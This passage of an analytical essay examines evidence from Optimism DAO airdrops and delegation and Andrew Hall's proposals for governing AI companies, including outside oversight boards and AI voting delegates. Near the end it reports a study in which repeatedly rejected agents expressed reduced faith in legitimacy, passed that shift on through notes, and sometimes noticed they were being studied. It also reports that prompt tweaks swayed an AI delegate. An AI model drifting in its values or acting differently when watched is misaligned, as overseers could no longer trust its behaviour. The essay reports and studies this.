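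The team also estimated the effects of seven bonuses. A bonus for taking part in a promotional campaign called SuperFest raised 30-day retention by 10 points, and one for using several connected networks raised it by 4.7. The bonus for frequent users lowered it by 7.1 points, perhaps because it went to farmers who sold their tokens and left. That estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval −13.9 to −0.3), and with seven bonuses tested, one result this weak could easily be due to chance. The bonus for delegating had no statistically significant effect.

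### Did participation last?

Delegates were not very active in the months after the second airdrop. *Token House participation and incentives*, by AxlVaz, CryptoChica and colleagues, counted 1,125 delegates in mid-2023, of whom 63 each had more than 0.25% of the voting power. Proposals for new projects needed support from four of those 63 to reach a vote, but only 27 of the 63 supported any, and 13 of those 27 gave the proposers no feedback.

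Vote totals held up better for a time. On Agora, the website where Optimism's delegates vote, most yes-or-no proposals in 2024 and 2025 drew roughly 45 to 65 million OP. The second airdrop can't explain much of this, since it distributed only 11.7 million OP in total. Optimism was also paying delegates directly. Its *Season 7 Retro Rewards* offered tokens to those in the top 100 who took part in more than 70% of votes. Over that season, in 2025, voting held steady, but delegates posted 22% fewer explanations of their votes and 25% less feedback than in the season before, according to *Token House participation and incentives: Season 7*.

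In 2026 the totals fell to roughly 22 to 29 million OP. That year the Optimism Foundation also narrowed what the DAO decides and paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. In *Governance Update #12*, it cited "low and decreasing" participation in that chamber, though airdropped tokens never gave anyone a vote there. Many technical upgrades now pass automatically unless enough voters object, so they leave no useful record of turnout.

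Later in 2026 Optimism dropped the promise of future airdrops, which Hall and Oak had considered an important reason for the scheme's success. The Foundation asked to move the 546.9 million OP still reserved for airdrops into a fund for business partnerships, and the Token House agreed by 17.97 million votes to 10.93 million. The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote* reported that 8.486 million of the votes in favour, more than the margin of victory, came from Test in Prod, a development team that says the Optimism Collective fully funds it.

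At that valuation, one OP was worth about 9 cents, down from about $2.40 at the second airdrop. The average reward of 38 OP had fallen in value from $91 to about $3.50. The fall in voting is hard to interpret because the rewards, the value of a holder's stake and the importance of the decisions all declined at around the same time.

The vote totals also count tokens, so they can't show whether the small holders of 2023 stayed. Researchers could check this by following the wallets that first delegated that February. A randomized experiment would be better. In *Proposal for Research Collaboration*, Oak drafted one with the voting platform Snapshot for early 2024. It would have given surprise "thank-you" tokens to randomly selected voters and compared their turnout at the next vote with everyone else's. Larger holders would have had a better chance of selection, to stop people splitting their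 tokens among many wallets. The analysis would therefore have needed to adjust for wealth.

Other DAOs are still trying to pay for participation. According to avsa.eth's *Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, the Ethereum Name Service scheduled a three-month pilot from 1 July 2026 to reward token holders who delegate to active delegates. The budget is 90,000 of its own tokens. Because the payments have a fixed end, the pilot should make it easier to see how many holders keep their delegates after the payments stop.

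## What does Hall conclude for platforms and AI companies, and does it follow?

Hall concludes that technology companies should give up some of their power to their users and, in his more recent writing, to outside overseers. The DAO evidence supports some of the details, such as rewarding people for taking part. But his plan for AI depends on a company being able to bind itself to the result of a vote, and the DAO evidence on that is much weaker.

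### Accidental monarchs

In a16z crypto's *Toppling the Internet's Accidental Monarchs*, Hall and Porter Smith compare the big platforms to James II, the king the English Parliament overthrew in 1688. James claimed he could write laws alone, and he repeatedly forced wealthy subjects to lend him money at low interest. Parliament then took over lawmaking and the approval of new taxes. Hall and Smith think the trust this created may have changed Britain's economic path.

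In Hall and Smith's account, the platforms became monarchs by accident. Good products attracted users, who attracted sellers and developers. By the time those contributors disliked the rules, they could not easily leave. Hall and Smith point to Amazon's disputes with its merchants and Apple's with app developers. They argue that a platform that credibly shares power will attract more investment from contributors, and that the public will see its decisions about speech as more legitimate.

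The comparison has a weak point. After 1688 the Crown still needed to borrow, and lenders could refuse, so it had a reason to keep its promises. Sellers who depend on Amazon can't refuse to deal with it so easily, so Amazon has less to gain from sharing power with them. Neither of Hall's DAO studies measured trust, investment or legitimacy, so they can't show whether platforms would gain from sharing power. Facebook's votes also suggest that a vote adds little legitimacy when hardly anyone takes part.

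Hall and Smith separate decisions that code can carry out from those that require judgment. A platform can write its fees or revenue shares into a smart contract, which will apply them automatically. Deciding whether a post breaks the rules requires judgment, so Hall and Smith would leave that to juries, expert panels or elected bodies. Most of what people argue about in AI also requires judgment.

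### Four lessons for AI platforms

Hall applied these ideas to AI in a VentureBeat article after the early 2024 controversy over images that Google's Gemini produced. He wants users to choose among many customized models, each with its own guardrails, or limits on what it will produce. He says some limits would still have to apply to every model a company offers, such as limits on satirical images of real people that might be defamatory. He argues that users should set these shared limits themselves, by proposing, debating and voting, and that the results should bind the company.

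Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had already consulted samples of the public. Hall calls these consultations great first steps but objects that they are expensive, that each panel meets only once, and that its members lack "skin in the game." He offers four lessons from blockchain projects for improving them. The only study he mentions is his work with Eliza Oak on Optimism's airdrop, which bears directly on just one of the four lessons.

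Hall suggests tying votes to something users value, such as tokens that double as credits for computing time. Neither DAO study tests this, because neither compares voters who have a stake with voters who don't. Everyone in the DAO samples had a stake, and most still didn't take part.

A computing credit is also a different kind of stake from a governance token. If a DAO makes a foolish decision, its token may lose value, so holders have a reason to think before voting. A credit buys about the same amount of computing whichever guardrail wins, so the vote hardly affects its value.

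Credits would also give more votes to customers who buy more. A company with $100,000 of credits would have 5,000 times the votes of a student with $20, unless the platform capped votes. That conflicts with Hall's preference for one vote per person where members want different things. The platform could also issue credits to itself or its allies and outvote everyone else, so someone would have to control how credits are issued.

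Hall's complaint about citizens' panels has some merit, but giving participants a stake may be the wrong solution. According to the Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes its own method of public deliberation, the rules produced by Anthropic's consultation included "AI should be more convenient." The institute blames the organizers for giving participants too little context. If it is right, better briefing would help more than credits would, and a standing panel with paid, rotating members could build expertise without selling votes. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and argues for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

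Hall recommends letting users delegate to experts, but the DAO evidence for this is mixed. Delegation hubs seem to increase delegation, but most tokens stay undelegated and the average delegate misses most votes. Hall also wants the experts for AI to be "validated", which DAO delegates don't have to be. If the AI company validated them, it would be choosing its own overseers.

Hall's lesson that platforms should **reward a record of participation** has the best support, at least in the short run, since delegation and voting both rose after Optimism's airdrop. But Hall wants to reward people who participate "meaningfully," and Optimism mostly rewarded things a computer can count. Someone would have to judge whether a user's comments on a guardrail were thoughtful, and farmers could now have a language model write the comments. Because the reward would be more voting tokens, early participants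 would also gain influence over later ones. Such rewards would build the experience Hall finds missing from panels, but also create a governing class of regulars.

Hall recommends that companies **write a constitution** setting out which proposals users may make, when the company may veto them and who gets how many votes. Neither study compares DAOs with and without a constitution. Optimism's later history is discouraging because its foundation narrowed what members decide despite the DAO's written rules.

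### Can a vote bind an AI company?

When a DAO votes to pay a developer, the smart contract controls the money and sends it. If users of an AI model vote to allow satire of politicians, no contract can carry that out, so company staff must decide what counts as satire, prepare training examples, retrain the model and check that it behaves as the voters wanted. They might do this honestly and still get it wrong, and the next version could undo the change without anyone outside the company noticing.

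A smart contract could hold a deposit that the company forfeits if it ignores a vote. But somebody would have to rule that the company had ignored the vote, so enforcement would depend more on that person than on the code. Automatic execution, the feature that made DAO votes worth studying, therefore mostly doesn't carry over to AI guardrails. An outside body with access to the company has to enforce the votes instead.

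By January 2026 Hall was proposing such a body. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, published by Free Systems, he argues that the "constitution" Anthropic had just issued for its model Claude does not restrain Anthropic, because the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic, but the company could retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who favored religious tolerance and abolished torture but left no institution that could hold his successors to his values.

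The reasons the companies give for these documents concern their models. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic explained that Claude should put human oversight first for now because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. OpenAI reorganized its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Hall instead asks who can overrule the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes part of this point in a passage Hall quotes, calling ordinary corporate governance "unlikely to be up to the task of governing AI companies."

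Military use is an early test of Hall's description. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that Claude's constitution does not govern the version that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. When the department demanded access for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, Anthropic refused and kept two limits, one of them on fully autonomous weapons. This fits Hall's description well, because Anthropic's leaders chose to keep the limits and nothing in the constitution obliged them to.

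As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only job is to prevent an AI dictatorship, whether by a company, a government or the AI itself. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for independent review, and employees could trigger the same delay by petition. If Anthropic would not accept that much, Hall argues, the board should at least be able to raise the alarm in public.

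One objection is that a company that restrains itself will lose to rivals that don't. Hall replies that the company could make its promise conditional on its rivals' promises, as states do in arms control. He also thinks that credible restraint might attract researchers and customers. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, though, he admits that companies' incentives to regulate themselves are often weak and that no outside pressure is currently strong enough on its own. Legislation might not make up for this in the United States because, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, regulating the contents of AI constitutions raises First Amendment problems.

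Hall's precedent for a contractual enforcer is the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, a company he long advised. The board is at best a partial precedent. Just Security notes that Meta is the only contributor to the board's trust and that the board's recommendations are not binding, although the money has not so far compromised its independence. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* recommends that an equivalent for AI control its own membership, have funds the company can't take back, and apply standards the company can't change for convenience. Hall describes the enforcer's access and powers in some detail but doesn't specify who would appoint or pay its members.

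Anthropic has since moved part of the way toward Hall's proposal. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it reports giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. This comes close to Hall's minimum, a well-informed outsider who can raise the alarm. But Anthropic announced only access and a right to publish, while Hall's board could also delay a release.

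Hall's board is very different from the user votes he proposed in 2024. Users would not elect it, and he argues for it from Polybius, Madison and the settlement of 1688, without DAO data. It may well be the better proposal, since a small board doesn't need millions of people to vote. But his research on voting and delegation provides very little evidence about whether it would work.

### AI delegates

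More recently, Hall has proposed addressing low turnout with AI delegates, agents that each keep track of decisions for one person and advise her or vote for her. He told Gilson that if everyone had such a "digital twin", it might "smooth out those participation gaps" in local politics.

The idea fits the findings from DAOs. A human delegate votes on about a third of proposals and shares only some of her supporters' opinions. An agent could read every proposal and follow one person's instructions on each, so voting would take that person almost no effort. But somebody still has to set up the agent. In the DAOs that Hall and Miyazaki studied, people who already voted were the most likely to delegate. If the same people adopt agents first, the gap in participation will widen before it narrows. Hall and two colleagues estimate that one in five Americans has asked ChatGPT for political advice,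 which gives some reason to expect wider use.

Hall wants to test agents where mistakes do little harm, as in DAO votes, and his own trial used shareholder proposals. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he gave a model the principles of ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote, and compared its recommendations with the firm's on 35 real proposals. The recommendations matched on more than 90% of them. Small changes in his instructions noticeably changed how often they matched, and adding a claim that big investors supported a proposal reversed one recommendation. Hall advises using AI as one adviser among many, and says he won't let his own delegate vote unsupervised again soon.

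Thirty-five proposals is a small sample, and Hall seems to have adjusted the instructions until they worked, which would inflate the match. *Beyond Bias*, another study of AI using ISS's guidelines, reports agreement on 75% of proposals. Recommendations can also change even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026), a consultancy's analysis published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, repeated identical questions about contested shareholder votes at different times and places. In 38% of the contests, a single model's vote changed at least once.

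*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), the largest test on DAOs, had an AI agent choose a side on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. The agent picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter, but most of these votes were lopsided, with a median of 99% of voting power behind the winner. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had 60% or less of the voting power, the agent picked it only 54.2% of the time. On the close votes with two main options, it did so 58.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

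Matching the result is also the wrong test for a personal delegate. Capponi and colleagues told their agent to choose whatever would most help the organization grow in the long run, and no individual's wishes came into it. A good delegate for someone who usually loses would disagree with the result most of the time. To test what Hall has in mind, researchers would need to ask token holders for their views, let agents vote for them, and then check whether the holders endorse those votes after reading the proposals. (The agent also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is far behind those of late 2026, so its score on close votes may understate what agents can do now.)

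Hall also worries that an agent's values will drift as it works. For Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, he and his collaborators ran 3,680 sessions in which models from three companies summarized a technical document. Half of the agents had adequate work rejected five or six times without a useful explanation. In a survey afterwards, these agents expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy than the others did, by about 2% to 5% of a seven-point scale. In a smaller follow-up, agents left notes for later sessions, and the change carried over to agents that had easy work.

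The shift is small and appeared in survey answers, not votes. According to the write-up, the agents may be playing a role, and there were clear signs that some had noticed they were in a study. Hall told Gilson that he still wants to connect the attitudes to behavior. Reading hundreds of near-identical treasury proposals is fairly repetitive work, so a DAO would be a reasonable place to look for that connection.

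The hardest problem is that AI companies control the models that agents run on and can change an agent's behavior at any time. Hall asks what would happen if a person told her agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. He proposes something like a fiduciary duty to the user, backed by technology that would make violations detectable, but he doesn't have a design for it. The problem is worst in the case he started with, because if users sent agents to vote on an AI company's guardrails, the company could be running most of the voters.

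Shared models could also concentrate power in another way. Hall imagines three AI systems casting 80% of shareholder votes, so that anyone who wants a proposal passed can study three models and ignore millions of shareholders. In a DAO, ten thousand holders who rely on the same model might vote almost as a bloc. They would amount to a super delegate that wouldn't appear in the delegation records.

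Others are already building or proposing such agents. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested in February 2026 that personal AI agents vote in DAOs, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. BeTrueCore, which promotes a rival system, accepts his diagnosis of low turnout but would rather protect human votes with cryptography. At Arbitrum, another Ethereum network, a project called Event Horizon runs a shared pool of votes for DAO members. After someone abused the pool with fake identities, the project routed all voting through AI agents, though members can still tell their agents how to vote. Agents make voting easier for fake members as well as real ones, so this abuse is likely to recur.

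Nathan Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, doubts that AI saves much effort, since people would have to manage the bots instead of the decisions. He has spent years promoting software that lets online communities govern themselves, and he grants that DAOs built on one such platform often suffered "nightmarish gaming and hacking." Still, he reluctantly sees promise in giving each community a single agent that carries out a constitution its members write in plain language, perhaps with a supermajority vote that can override it. This would need far fewer agents than Hall's plan, but it would leave the community dependent on whoever controls the model.

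Agents are not yet good at governing together, either. When Hall asked a group of agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they got almost nothing done.

### The crypto industry's verdict

Weiss reported that investors and founders had soured on DAOs by June 2026. He quotes posts by two investors, Ali Yahya of a16z crypto and Jake Brukhman of CoinFund. Yahya's complaint about direct democracy doesn't undermine the advice to delegate, since Hall and Smith had made the same complaint. Brukhman's view that governance mostly happens away from the blockchain is a bigger problem for Hall, who held up DAOs as a model because their votes take effect. If the real decisions are made in private conversations beforehand, a DAO is closer to Facebook's consultations than it looks.

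These are short posts by crypto investors and include no data. Opinion also isn't unanimous. Yahya still expects new founders to reinvent the DAO. Simon Hudson's DAO manages an AI artist that has sold millions of dollars' worth of work. He told Weiss, who remains skeptical, that DAOs are "certainly not" dead, though many people "have been burned by them".

Even some backers of DAOs now think the early versions failed, which weakens the case for copying DAOs wholesale. An AI company would also start with users who are less interested and decisions that code can't enforce. That judgment matters less for Hall's current use of DAOs, which is to find out how AI delegates go wrong. A DAO with poor turnout and a few dominant voters is still a good place to check whether an agent votes the way its owner wanted.
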